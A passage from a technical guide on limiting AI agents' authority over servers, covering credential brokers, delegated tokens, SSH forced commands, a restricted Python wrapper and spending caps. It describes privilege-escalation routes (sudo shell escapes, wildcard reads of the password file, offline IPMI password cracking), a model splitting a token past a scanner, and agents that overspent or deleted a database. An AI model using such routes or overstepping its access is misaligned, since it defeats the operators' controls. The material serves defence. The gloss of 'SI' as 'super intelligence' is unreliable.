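The second is that one restriction near the resource can block many routes to it. If the operator removes "delete file" from the agent's list of operations but leaves a general shell, the agent can still delete the file with a shell command or a script. To block these routes near the agent, the operator has to think of every one and block each separately. If the account has no permission to delete, every route that uses the account fails. The separation at Replit works this way, as does equipment that offers a user role without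 the dangerous operation.

Enforcing limits far from the agent also has a drawback, because the layers there have information about accounts and tables but none about tasks. A database can refuse all deletions, but it can't check whether the agent tried a restart first or whether the user wanted the email sent. Conditions like these have to be enforced closer to the agent, where the information is available, and they will be easier to get around. It therefore makes sense to remove an operation at the farthest layer if the task never needs it, and to use the nearer layers for operations the task needs only sometimes.

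For the full disk on the third machine, removing the dangerous operation means giving the agent an account that cannot delete and having a scheduled job under a different account delete old logs. The agent can still read the status and report if the job fails.

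## Keeping the operator's credentials away from the agent

Giving an agent an account without delete permission is only useful if the agent cannot access a more powerful account. If the agent can read a file containing the administrator's password, it has the administrator's authority.

Keeping that password out of the agent's reach is one of three separate decisions. The operator also has to choose whose identity the agent uses and what its credential (the password, key or token that proves who is asking) permits, and getting one right does little for the others. Vercel's *How v0 authenticates to Snowflake without exposing the user's OAuth token* describes how v0, a tool that builds applications from plain-language requests, connects to Snowflake, a data warehouse. The code that v0 writes uses the connected user's role in Snowflake but never receives the user's token, so it can't leak the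 token. It can still run any query the role allows, which for a powerful role includes deleting tables.

An agent with its own read-only account can do little harm itself, but if its key is stored in an environment variable, anyone who steals the key can use it from anywhere.

### Whose name goes on the action

Letting an agent use the operator's login is the quickest arrangement and the worst. The logs record everything the agent does under the operator's name, so if a web machine is switched off at 3 a.m., nobody can tell from the log whether the operator or the agent did it. Cutting off the agent means changing the operator's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, reports that giving agents personal and work logins has quickly become common. It warns that the practice is especially damaging in areas such as finance and health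 records, where a person must not be able to plausibly deny a transaction. Running an agent under one's own account on a laptop has the same effect, even if nobody hands over a password.

A separate agent account fixes both problems. The agent's actions appear in the log under its own name, and the operator can disable its account without affecting anyone else's. But it creates a new problem when several people can give the agent instructions. Suppose the agent is allowed to power-cycle the web machines and an intern is not. If the intern asks the agent to do it, the machine checks only the agent's account and allows it. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

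The third arrangement is an agent account that also carries the requesting user's identity. The service can then allow only what both parties may do:

A(effective) = A(agent) ∩ A(user)

where each A is a set of permissions and ∩ means "what the two have in common". The intern's request now fails because power cycling is missing from the intern's set.

OAuth's token exchange standard defines a way for a token to name both the user and the program acting for them. The program presents the user's token and its own to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and gets back a new token with the user as its subject and the program as its "actor". If the new token names only the user, the standard calls this impersonation, and the receiving service can't distinguish it from a borrowed login. When one agent calls another, the token can also list earlier actors as a history for the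 log, but services may base decisions only on the subject and the current actor. Token exchange doesn't compute the intersection of the user's and the program's permissions, so the authorization server or the receiving service has to apply it.

| | Borrowed login | Agent account | Agent account with the user's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the log | the operator | the agent | both |
| Permissions that apply | all of the operator's | the agent's | those both have, if something checks |
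| To cut off the agent | change the operator's password | disable the agent's account | disable the account or end one user's delegation |

A plain agent account is enough for the four machines as long as the agent works overnight on the operator's standing instructions. Once colleagues can send it requests, the operator needs either the third arrangement or a strict rule about who may message it.

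NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them, which is close to the third arrangement. But the US has no finished standard for this yet. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, consists mostly of questions, such as how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict at deployment, and how delegation should work when an agent acts for a person.

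The formula above misses a case that one of their questions raises. A user may have permission to read each of five sources, but an agent can combine them into an answer more sensitive than any single source. Checking the intersection source by source would not block that answer.

The paper also covers only agents inside an organisation and leaves agents from untrusted outsiders for later. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that there were over 600 formal responses. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises filings to NIST on securing agents, in which companies including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare supported unique agent credentials, limited authorization and very fast revocation. Their support isn't surprising, since several of them sell identity services. Filers generally saw NIST's existing digital identity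 guidelines as a foundation that doesn't yet fully cover agents.

According to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which has replaced "AI" in the project's name.) Operators setting up an agent this year will have to work from the general advice.

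### Limiting what a stolen or misused credential can do

Many agents start with a static API key, a fixed string that a service accepts until someone cancels it. NIST says this is often the fastest way to get a prototype running, but doesn't estimate how many agents hold such keys. A static key doesn't prove who is using it, and it usually gives access to the whole service. People also leave keys in configuration files, notes and logs.

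A short token lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. If a token expires after 15 minutes, an attacker who finds it in yesterday's log cannot use it. Expiry helps much less when an attacker is currently steering the agent, because an action such as a power cycle takes only one request. It also doesn't help if the agent holds the refresh token, a longer-lived credential that obtains new access tokens. The refresh token needs to stay with the program that renews the access tokens.

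The program still has to prove its identity to get its first token, and using a static key for that would bring back the original problem. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes the usual answer, workload identity. The platform running the program issues it a token that attests to its identity, and the program exchanges this for a very short-lived access token. SPIFFE, one of the standards that Booth and colleagues are considering, gives programs cryptographic identities for this purpose. Cloudflare objects that many services don't accept identity tokens, so platforms have to build their own exchange. Cloudflare sells an alternative, but the objection is fair, because plenty of equipment accepts only a username and password.

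Scopes limit what a token permits, but an OAuth scope often covers a whole type of operation, as the "transfer" example showed. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST mentions, let a program request more specific permission, such as to power cycle one named machine. Transaction Tokens, another specification in NIST's post, are meant to carry the context of a request along a chain of people and agents, so that authority shrinks as each one delegates to the next. In both cases, the service that receives the final request has to interpret and enforce these details.

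**Tokens that work on only one machine.** Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) changes this in three steps:

1. The program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. The authorization server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. With every request, the program sends a fresh statement of the method, the address and the time, signed with the private key.

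A thief who copies a bound token from a log can't use it without the private key, which is needed to produce the signature. Malicious code on the machine that holds the key can produce the signature if it has permission to use the key. Storing the key in a security chip keeps the code from copying it, but the code can still use it. Binding therefore doesn't prevent an agent that has followed a malicious instruction from misusing the token on its own machine.

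**Tokens that the holder can narrow.** Researchers at Google introduced macaroons in 2014. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions that later holders can't remove. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code, which nobody can compute without the key or work backwards to find the key. The service starts with a secret key K and an identifier id, and computes

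s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Each new restriction cᵢ then produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The token contains the identifier, the restrictions so far and only the latest code. The holder can add a restriction by computing the next code from the current one, but can't remove one, because that would require the previous code, which the token no longer contains. The service has K, so it can recompute the chain and compare the last code with the one in the token. It also checks that every restriction holds.

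Suppose a program starts with a macaroon for all three web machines. It adds "only the second machine", "only power cycle" and "only before 03:15", then gives the restricted macaroon to the agent. The agent could add "only before 03:05" and pass the macaroon to a helper, but neither can use it to access the other two machines.

The token has to be narrowed before the agent receives it, because the agent could keep a copy of the broad version. Macaroons also don't track how many times they have been used. If an agent passes a token that allows one power cycle to two helpers, both can use it and the machine may lose power twice, as with Zhou and Zhang's two purchases. Server hardware generally doesn't accept macaroons, so on the four machines a program in front of the equipment would have to check the tokens and count their uses.

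### What the Model Context Protocol leaves to the service

The Model Context Protocol has authorization rules for the connection between an agent's program and a tool server. Booth and colleagues describe OAuth as its primary authorization method and note that the protocol follows the draft of OAuth 2.1. For tool servers reached over the web, the rules specify how the agent's program finds the authorization server, gets a token for that tool server and sends it with each request. The tool server must refuse tokens meant for other services.

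It also must not pass the agent's token on to a system behind it. Otherwise, that system couldn't tell which program was calling, and a token for one service would also give access to another.

The protocol makes authorization optional, which weakens these protections. Tool servers that run as local programs normally take their credentials from the environment, often as a static key in a variable.

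The protocol's rules also don't apply past the tool server. The service decides what each scope means and which arguments to accept, and whoever builds the tool server decides how it logs in to the systems behind it. A tool server for the four machines could follow every rule in the protocol and still hold a single administrator password that works on all of them.

### One power cycle through a credential broker

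A credential broker is a separate process that holds a credential and attaches it to permitted requests, so the agent never has it. Anthropic moved to one from a simpler design. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company's hosted service originally kept everything in one container, including the credentials and the code that Claude wrote. A prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and follows as if its user had written it, could expose the tokens just by getting Claude to read its own environment. An attacker with the tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

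Anthropic put the tokens where the sandbox can't reach them. Narrower tokens would have helped, but the company didn't want to depend on them, because that would mean assuming Claude can't do certain things with a limited token. Such assumptions go out of date as models improve.

For Git, Anthropic uses a repository's token to copy the repository into the sandbox and connects it to the local Git setup, so that the agent can push and pull without handling the token. The safety of this depends on where the token is stored, which the post doesn't say. In ordinary Git, a token written into the remote address is saved in a configuration file that any program in the sandbox can read. For other tools, a proxy receives a token tied to the session, fetches the real credentials from a vault and makes the call.

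OpenAI, Cloudflare, Vercel and Docker offer similar arrangements. The steps below follow one request through a broker that combines their features. The agent's request is to power-cycle the second web server through Redfish, a standard for managing servers over the web.

The sandbox variable that would normally hold the credential can instead hold a placeholder, a meaningless string. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes attaching the real key only at the network boundary. Snowflake's client programs expect a token, so Vercel supplies a fixed, public 72-byte string as a placeholder. Cloudflare's examples don't need a placeholder because the broker adds the authentication header.

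**Identifying the sender.** The agent's program sends an encrypted request to the controller, the small computer in the server that switches the server's power. The broker has to decrypt the request to read it, so Cloudflare and Vercel create a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, which that sandbox trusts. The broker then has to establish which sandbox sent the request. The placeholder can't prove this because anyone may know it.

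Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes a firewall that sits outside the sandbox and adds a signed identity token to requests it forwards to a proxy. The token identifies the team, project and sandbox. The proxy should check the token's signature, issuer and expiry time, and that the token was meant for that proxy. For Snowflake, v0's proxy then looks up the chat that the sandbox belongs to and the user connected to that chat.

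The **destination check** compares the address in the request with the addresses for which the broker may use this credential. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* strongly recommends listing specific addresses, though it also allows unrestricted use. v0's proxy is stricter. It ignores the address the sandbox supplies and works out the Snowflake address from the stored credential, so generated code can't redirect the token.

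A check on the address can miss domain fronting, in which a program names an allowed host when it opens an encrypted connection but a different host in the encrypted request. If the same infrastructure serves both hosts, the request may reach the second one. A broker that decrypts the request can replace the second name with the allowed one.

The broker's policy check covers the method, path and body of each request, because an agent with access to the right machine could still send it the wrong command. A power cycle, for example, is a POST request to the machine's reset action, with the type of reset given in the body. If the broker didn't read the body, the agent could switch the machine off and leave it off.

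The matchers in Vercel's firewall select the requests that get the credential, but they don't block the rest. A request that matches no rule still goes to the same host, without the credential. It can't cycle the power, but it could carry data out if the host accepts anonymous uploads. To block such requests, the operator has to add a final rule that rejects everything the earlier rules didn't handle.

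**Attaching the credential.** Vercel's first proxy for Snowflake used the obvious method, which is to search the request for the placeholder and replace it with the real token. This could leak the token into the sandbox. Generated code could write a database query that contained the placeholder as ordinary text. The proxy would replace the placeholder with the token, and Snowflake would return the token to the sandbox as a query result.

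The current proxy works from the structure of each type of request. Stricter text matching wouldn't have helped, because the code in the sandbox controls the text. For ordinary queries, the proxy sets the authentication header and leaves the body alone. For logins, it reads the body as structured data and fills in only the token field. If the placeholder appears anywhere else, the proxy rejects the request and logs it as misuse.

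Anthropic's vault lets the operator choose between the header and the body. Anthropic recommends using the header alone where that works, but both are enabled if the operator omits the setting when creating a credential.

Redfish's simplest login method combines the username and password and encodes them. A client would encode the placeholder too, so a search would not find it, and the broker has to write the whole header itself.

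The broker forwards the request to the controller over a new encrypted connection. It also records which sandbox asked, what it asked for and what came back, leaving out the secret.

**Cleaning the reply.** Existing brokers are weakest at removing secrets from replies. Anthropic replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so if a program uses the stored secret to obtain a session token, that token comes back to the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to obtain the token themselves and store it in the vault.

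Vercel's Snowflake proxy also lets session tokens through. v0's helper closes its connection after each query, which ends the session at once, and Snowflake ends idle sessions after four hours by default. That is a reasonable compromise for database queries, but a stolen token would work until its session ended.

Redfish has the same weakness, because a client that opens a session receives its session token in a header of the reply. The broker should open the session itself, keep the token and remove that header from anything it returns. It should also remove copies of the credential from error pages, since some servers include the request's headers in them. Searching for the exact string will miss a copy that is encoded or split, as when OpenAI's model split a token in two to get past a scanner. The main protection is therefore to put the secret only where the agent can't get a server to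 repeat it, with searching the reply as a backup.

In its first 15 days, v0's proxy attached credentials to roughly 13,000 requests and detected no misuse of the placeholder. This is good evidence that the strict rule doesn't interfere with normal work, but it is very little evidence about attacks, because Vercel doesn't report that anyone tried one.

Some connections can't work this way. Amazon's cloud services require the client to compute a signature from the secret, so a client that has only a placeholder produces an invalid signature. Vercel's firewall can't insert credentials into connections to Postgres databases. For these, a program outside the sandbox has to hold the credential and make the whole request.

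### How a broker can fail

A broker that attaches the credential to whatever the agent sends is a confused deputy, because an attacker who controls the agent can use the credential without seeing it. Cloudflare's simplest example attaches a secret to every request for github.com, which is fine as an illustration but would be a poor policy. Everyone's repositories share that address, so checking the destination doesn't distinguish the operator's code from a stranger's public page. The broker would also have to check the path and the operation.

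Even with those checks, a broker can't reduce the permissions of the account it uses. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) recommends giving injected credentials the least access the work requires. If the broker holds the operator's administrator password, one mistake in its policy could give the agent full administrator access. The same mistake would expose much less if the account could only read and cycle the power.

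If three agents share one broker and one account, the controller's log shows the same name for all of them, which is the same problem as with the borrowed login. Anthropic's vault credentials apply to every thread in a session with several agents, so the outside service may not be able to tell those agents apart either. Separate accounts are the cleanest fix. If the equipment allows only a few accounts, the broker's log has to identify which agent sent each request, and its clock has to agree with the controller's so that someone can match the entries in the two logs.

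An agent that runs under the same user account as the password manager can usually read the manager's files or request passwords from it while it's unlocked. Encryption on disk doesn't prevent this, because the manager has to decrypt a password to use it. A vault on the agent's host helps only if the agent can't act as the vault's user or gain administrator access to the host. A broker on another machine, or outside the agent's virtual machine, is much safer. Tuttle notes that Vercel's firewall keeps its secrets and policies out of reach even when code has full control inside the sandbox.

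In Docker's setup, storing a credential and approving its use are separate steps, so a tool package can't access a key just because the key is in the store. That reduces mistakes, but an operator could still approve too broad a list.

The agent can also ask a person for the password. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation for asking the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that such requests can be used to collect credentials, and the protocol's specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information. An operator who pastes a password into the chat bypasses every control in the broker. Users should know that the agent never needs a password, and anyone who pastes one should change it immediately.

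### Separate accounts on the four machines

Three of the four machines are web servers, and the fourth, db-1, is a database server. Each has a management controller on its main board that keeps running when the operating system hangs, so an agent can cycle the power on a machine that no longer responds to anything else.

Controllers have their own user accounts, separate from the operating system's. Two standards define roles for these accounts: Redfish and the older IPMI, which doesn't run over the web. The operator creates one account for the agent on each controller, each with a different password.

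| Controller | What the task needs | IPMI level | Redfish role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three web machines | read status, cycle power | Operator | Operator |
| db-1 | read status | User | ReadOnly |

With these roles, db-1's controller refuses a power cycle even if the agent wrongly requests one and a mistake in the broker's policy lets the request through. This is the main reason to use the roles as well as a broker.

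On the web machines, the standard roles are too broad. IPMI's Operator level can switch a machine off, change what it starts up from and clear its log of hardware events. Redfish's Operator role can restart the machine because it has a privilege for configuring components, which also covers things like firmware settings. Neither role limits power cycles to one per day. Some manufacturers offer finer control. HPE's controllers have a separate privilege for power and reset, and an account with only that privilege and permission to log in fits the task better. Without such a privilege, the program that holds the credential has to refuse the extra operations.

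In Redfish, even a ReadOnly user can change its own password. If the broker forwarded such a request, the agent could lock the broker out of db-1, so the policy should allow only reads on db-1.

IPMI 2.0 also has a flaw that could let an agent recover a password it was never given. When someone starts to log in, the controller sends back a value computed from that account's password before the person has proved anything. Anyone who can reach the controller over the network and knows a username can collect the value and test guesses against it offline. An agent with a network route to db-1's controller could do this for the administrator's account. The operator should turn off IPMI over the network if Redfish can replace it. If IPMI has to stay, the accounts need long random passwords, and only the program holding the credential should be able to reach the controllers.

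The controller accounts cover seven of the ten pairs if "status" means the state of the power and hardware. A controller can report that a server is on even when its web service has stopped responding. Checking the service itself and performing the three service restarts require a separate account on each web machine's operating system, and that account should have no other permissions.

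## Building a restricted command wrapper

Administrators had to limit programs' authority long before AI agents existed. In *Secure Automation*, Napier (2004) wrote that on the Unix systems he saw, scripts that needed some access as root, the administrator account, usually got full root access. These scripts often logged in to other machines over SSH, the standard remote login protocol, using an unrestricted root key with no passphrase. Anyone who obtained the key file could control every machine that accepted it.

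Napier's remedy combines three ordinary features: an SSH key that can run only one command, an account without root access, and a rule that lets this account run one exact step as root. It needs almost no changes to handle the service restarts on the three web machines.

### A key, an account and a rule

An SSH key has a private half, which stays with the program that logs in, and a public half, which goes into a file called `authorized_keys` on the machine that accepts it. Normally the key opens a shell, which runs whatever the user types. If the key's line in `authorized_keys` has a `command=` option, the server runs that command instead of the one the user requested. This is called a forced command. Oracle's *Configuring the OpenSSH Server For User Access* recommends it for keys that scripts use, because these often have no passphrase. An agent working overnight may also need a key without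 a passphrase, because nobody is there to type one.

Napier's example script moves a web server's error log to a new file and restarts the server. His simplest version attaches a forced command to a root key, so the whole script runs as root. In the better version, the key belongs to a new account with no root access, and the account's group can edit the server's configuration file. Only the restart runs as root, through sudo, which runs commands as another user according to rules in the `sudoers` file.

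On each web machine, the operator creates an account called `restarter` and adds one line to its `authorized_keys`:

```
restrict,from="192.0.2.10",command="/usr/bin/sudo -n /usr/bin/systemctl restart web.service" ssh-ed25519 AAAA...
```

and one rule to `sudoers`:

```
restarter ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart web.service
```

The `from` option limits the key to one address, and `restrict` turns off extra features such as network forwarding. `NOPASSWD` lets the command run without anyone typing a password. The rule includes the command's arguments, so `systemctl stop web.service` and attempts to restart any other service fail.

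Unix can also lend authority through setuid, which makes a program run with its owner's authority no matter who starts it. Napier recommends setting the owner to a special-purpose account instead of root wherever possible. His examples are Perl setuid scripts, but Linux and current versions of Perl no longer support setuid scripts. Setuid is also a poor fit for agents, because whoever starts the program controls its environment variables and open files, and any of these can make it behave incorrectly. An agent that connects over SSH with a forced command controls little more than one line of text.

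Some other details have changed since 2004, and an operator who copies Napier's commands will run into them:

- OpenSSH has dropped DSA, the key type he creates. Ed25519 is a good replacement.
- He turns off individual SSH features with options such as `no-pty` and `no-port-forwarding`. They still work, but `restrict` covers them all, including any that later versions add.
- He says to stop sudo from remembering passwords by setting `passwd_timeout` to 0. That option controls how long sudo waits for someone to type. The right one is `timestamp_timeout`.
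- He says special accounts should have no valid password or shell. The SSH server uses the account's shell to start the forced command, so `restarter` needs a working shell, though still no password.

The password setting matters most if an agent runs under the operator's own account. By default, sudo doesn't require the password again for five minutes after a correct entry, and Napier warns that an attacker who can run programs as that user can use sudo during that time without knowing the password. Current versions apply this period separately to each terminal, which doesn't help if the agent is running in the terminal where the operator typed the password.

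Ubuntu now ships a rewrite of sudo that leaves out some options, so it's worth testing the rules on the actual machine. `sudo -l -U restarter` lists everything the account may run through sudo.

### How limited sudo access becomes full access

Napier says the most obvious sudo configurations "can be easily escalated to unlimited root access". He lists the kinds of command that allow it:

- editors and viewers that can start a shell, such as `vi` and `less`
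- commands that write to any file, such as `tee`
- commands that change who may use a file, such as `chmod`
- commands that schedule jobs for root
- in some cases, commands that read any file, such as `cat`, because they can expose the password file
- any command stored in a directory the user can write to

An operator could easily make this mistake with a harmless-looking rule for reading a service's status. `systemctl status` shows long output in `less`, which runs any command the user types after an exclamation mark. In older versions of systemd, someone allowed to run only `sudo systemctl status` could open a root shell this way. On the four machines, the fix is to read the status without root, which works for most services.

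Wildcards cause similar trouble because an asterisk in a rule's arguments also matches spaces. A rule that allows `cat /var/log/messages*`, meant to cover a log and its older copies, therefore allows `cat /var/log/messages /etc/shadow`, which also prints the password file.

Napier's own examples have two of these weaknesses. One of his scripts runs a password checker as root from his home directory, although his list includes commands in user-writable directories. Less obviously, the error-log account can edit the web server's configuration and then restart the server as root. Apache, the server in the example, can send its log to another program, which it normally starts as root, so someone who took over the account could name any program in the configuration, restart Apache and gain full control. The forced command makes a takeover hard, but if the script has a bug, the sudo rule does little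 to limit the damage.

An exact rule for restarting a service is narrow only if the account can't change what the service runs, so `restarter` has no write access to the web service's configuration or program files.

For jobs that one exact rule can't express, Napier recommends single-purpose wrappers, "small scripts written to do exactly what is required".

### The wrapper for the four machines

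The agent needs ten operations, but a forced command provides only one. However, the SSH server saves the user's original request in the variable `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`, which the forced command can read. O'Reilly's *Running root Commands via SSH* gives a script that takes the first word of the request, runs the matching program for `backups`, `messages` or `settime`, and returns "Permission denied" for anything else.

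The wrapper below works the same way but doesn't run as root. It runs on a fifth machine, a gateway, under an account called `fleet`. The agent runs elsewhere and has a key that can start only this program. To power-cycle the second web machine, the agent runs `ssh fleet@gateway cycle web-2`.

```python
#!/usr/bin/python3 -I
# /usr/local/bin/fleet: runs one of ten fixed operations for the agent.
import os, subprocess, sys, syslog, time

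LIB = "/usr/local/libexec/fleet/"     # holds the three fixed programs
USED = "/var/lib/fleet/"              # one file per power cycle used
TABLE = {"status":  ["web-1", "web-2", "web-3", "db-1"],   # 4 pairs
         "restart": ["web-1", "web-2", "web-3"],           # 3 pairs
         "cycle":   ["web-1", "web-2", "web-3"]}           # 3 pairs
request = os.environ.get("SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND", "")

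def finish(code, answer):
    # !a escapes line breaks, so a request cannot forge a log entry.
    syslog.syslog(f"{request[:80]!a} -> {answer[:200]!a}")
    print(answer)
    sys.exit(code)

words = request.split()
if len(words) != 2 or words[1] not in TABLE.get(words[0], []):
    finish(77, "FORBIDDEN: not one of the ten requests. Do not retry.")
verb, machine = words

if verb == "cycle":
    try:      # "x" creates the file, or fails if it already exists.
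        open(USED + machine + time.strftime("-%Y-%m-%d"), "x").close()
    except FileExistsError:
        finish(77, "FORBIDDEN: power cycle already used today. Report it.")

try:          # A list of arguments, so no shell interprets them.
    run = subprocess.run([LIB + verb, machine], env={}, text=True,
                         timeout=60, stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL,
                         capture_output=True)
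    code, output = run.returncode, run.stdout.strip()
except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
    code, output = 75, ""
if code == 0:
    finish(0, "OK: " + output)
if code == 75 and verb != "cycle":    # 75 means a temporary failure.
    finish(75, "TRY AGAIN: temporary failure. Wait 30 seconds.")
finish(70, "FAILED: read the status, then report. Do not retry.")
```

The request must be exactly two words, and the pair must be in the table. `cycle db-1` fails because db-1 isn't in the list for `cycle`. `restart web-1; rm -rf /` fails because it has five words. Even if a semicolon got through, it wouldn't start a second command as it would in a shell, because the wrapper starts the program directly with a list of arguments.

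Three small programs carry out the commands. `restart` logs in to the named machine with the key described above. `cycle` uses the credential broker to send the reset, so the wrapper contains no controller password. `status` prints fixed fields showing whether the power is on and, except on db-1, whether the web service responds. It doesn't pass on text from web pages or logs, where someone could hide instructions for the agent.

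The wrapper is only as strong as the permissions on its files:

| File | Owner | What the agent could do if it could write there |
|---|---|---|
| The wrapper | root | add an eleventh request |
| The three programs | root | replace "restart" with any command |
| `authorized_keys` on the gateway and the web machines | root | remove the forced command and get a shell |
| `sudoers` on the web machines | root | allow itself everything |
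| The directory of used power cycles | `fleet` | delete today's file and cycle the power again |
| The log | root | erase its tracks |

The directories matter as much as the files, because anyone who can write to a directory can replace a file in it, whoever owns the file. Napier is particularly concerned about `authorized_keys`, which normally sits in the user's home directory. On many networks the home directories were on a shared drive that attackers could write to, so he moved the file to local storage with the `AuthorizedKeysFile` setting. For accounts like `fleet`, root should own the file there. The operator can also set `ForceCommand` for `fleet` in the SSH server's own configuration, so that even a newly added key can only start the wrapper.

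The directory of used power cycles is the exception in the table, because the wrapper runs as `fleet` and has to create files there. The agent has no other way to log in as `fleet`, and the wrapper never deletes anything, so the agent can't restore a power cycle it has used. A scheduled job running as root deletes old files.

If a bug in the wrapper let an attacker take control of the `fleet` account, the attacker could restart the three services and cycle the power without the daily limit. The other machines would still refuse everything else, because `restarter` can run only one command and the broker forwards only the requests in its policy, so the attacker would need a second flaw to get root on a web machine.

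### One power cycle a day, with two agents asking

A natural way to write the daily limit is to read the count, check that it's zero, cycle the power and then add one. With a single agent this usually works. With two agents it can fail like this:

| Time | Request from agent A | Request from agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 03:10:00.000 | reads the count: 0 | |
| 03:10:00.001 | | reads the count: 0 |
| 03:10:00.002 | cycles the power | |
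| 03:10:00.003 | | cycles the power |
| 03:10:00.004 | writes 1 | |
| 03:10:00.005 | | writes 1 |

Both requests pass the check, and the machine loses power twice, but the record shows only one power cycle. If 20 agents sent the request in the same instant, all 20 could pass. Agents watching the same machine will notice a failure at about the same time, so their requests can easily coincide. A single agent can also cause this by sending a second request before the first has finished.

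The fix is to check and record in a single step, which the wrapper does by creating a file named after the machine and the date. With the `"x"` option, Python has the operating system check whether the file exists and, if not, create it, all in one indivisible operation. If two requests arrive together, one creates the file and the other gets an error.

The wrapper creates the file before it cuts the power. If the gateway crashes in between, the operator loses that day's power cycle, which is better than getting two. If the disk is full, the wrapper can't create the file, so it stops without cutting the power.

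To raise the limit to 20 restarts a day, the wrapper can try file names ending in 1 to 20 and refuse the request once all of them exist.

The files work only if every request goes through the same gateway. With two gateways, each would keep its own directory and the limit would double. They would have to share a database, which can also check and record in one step:

```
UPDATE cycles SET used = used + 1
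WHERE machine = 'web-2' AND day = CURRENT_DATE AND used < 1;
```

If the database reports that it changed one row, the gateway may cycle the power. If it reports none, the limit has been reached. If the database doesn't respond, the gateway should refuse, because otherwise anyone who could disconnect the database could remove the limit.

The wrapper counts calendar days, so a limit of one power cycle per day would allow one at 23:59 and another at 00:01. That may be acceptable for a web server. For equipment that needs time to cool or settle, the wrapper should store the time of the last cycle and require a full 24 hours before the next. It should hold a lock while it checks and updates that time.

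### Why amounts need caps

Unlimited restarts on three web servers can at worst keep the sites offline, but when each operation costs money, a missing limit quickly gets expensive. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, describes the most expensive agent incident he has come across this year. Agents running under a single engineer's account ran up a cloud bill of around $500,000 in about 36 hours, or nearly $14,000 an hour. Thakker doesn't name the company or say what the agents were doing, so his account is the only evidence for the figure.

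InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline to scan DN42, a hobbyist network. The agent decided it needed five large servers with 48 processors each, plus load balancers. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole arrangement. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Amazon eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. By community estimates, a server costing $5 a month would have been enough.

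No attacker was involved in that case, or in one that the security firm Mandiant reported. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000, or roughly $3.30 each. A limit of 100 calls an hour would have kept the loss to around $330.

Such limits still seem to be uncommon. In a survey that the consultancy Cognizant published in *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026), 36% of organisations reported runaway agent sessions with a material effect on their budget or operations, and only 32% had a safeguard that stops an agent from repeating itself. Cognizant sells help with this kind of problem, so the figures deserve some caution.

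A spending cap has to apply when the agent makes a request, while the wrapper can still refuse it. Cloud providers' budget alerts are a poor substitute. According to InfoQ, Amazon's budget controls rely on billing data that lags by up to 24 hours, so they act after the money is spent. Amazon's activity log records the start of a server within minutes, but that is still after the request.

For servers that charge by the hour, the most that an agent can spend is

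S = n × p × t

where n is the number of servers that may run at once, p is the hourly price of the most expensive type the agent may start, and t is the time until someone checks. With five servers at $0.10 an hour and nobody looking for 36 hours, S is $18.

All three numbers need a limit. The DN42 agent initially planned only five servers, so a cap on the number alone would have allowed all of them. The wrapper should therefore fix the server type to one small option. InfoQ reports that the AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt advises also blocking expensive types for the whole account, which works even if the agent bypasses the wrapper. The cap on the number of servers has to apply to those running rather than those started, because a limit of five starts a day would allow 35 to be running after a week if nothing shut them down.

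When requests vary in price, as calls to a language model do, the wrapper can reserve the maximum cost before each call and return the unused amount afterward. The reservation has to be indivisible for the same reason as the daily power cycle. Otherwise, ten agents could each see the same $100 left in a shared budget and each spend it, overdrawing the budget by $900.

Thakker's suggested policy for coding agents ends the session when it reaches a cap on spending or running time. Cloud servers keep incurring charges after the agent has stopped, so a person or a scheduled job also has to shut them down.

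### Limits in the equipment itself

A wrapper restricts only the requests that pass through it, whereas a limit in the equipment applies to every request.

Engineers call such a limit an interlock when the equipment physically can't do something until a condition holds, as with the door switch on a microwave oven. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, shows why interlocks matter. It gave six patients massive overdoses, partly because of software errors. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had some of the same errors, but they only blew fuses because it also had separate protective circuits. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

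Online services can enforce limits of this kind too. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes an agent that wiped a database the startup PocketOS hosted on Railway. Railway already held data deleted through its web dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions through its API, which agents use, took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, so the owner has time to undo an agent's deletion.

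The controllers on the four machines have no setting that limits power cycles to one a day, so the wrapper has to count them. For a pump or a furnace, the operator can often set limits in the device's own control unit, which might ignore a second start command within ten minutes or reject any temperature above a fixed maximum. The agent's account must not be able to change these settings.

**Losing contact.** Equipment also needs a safe state, which it enters automatically when it loses contact with its controller. This is usually "off" for a heater, "on" for a cooling pump, and "carry on as before" for a server. Someone who knows the equipment has to choose the safe state in advance, because the agent can't send it commands once the connection is lost.

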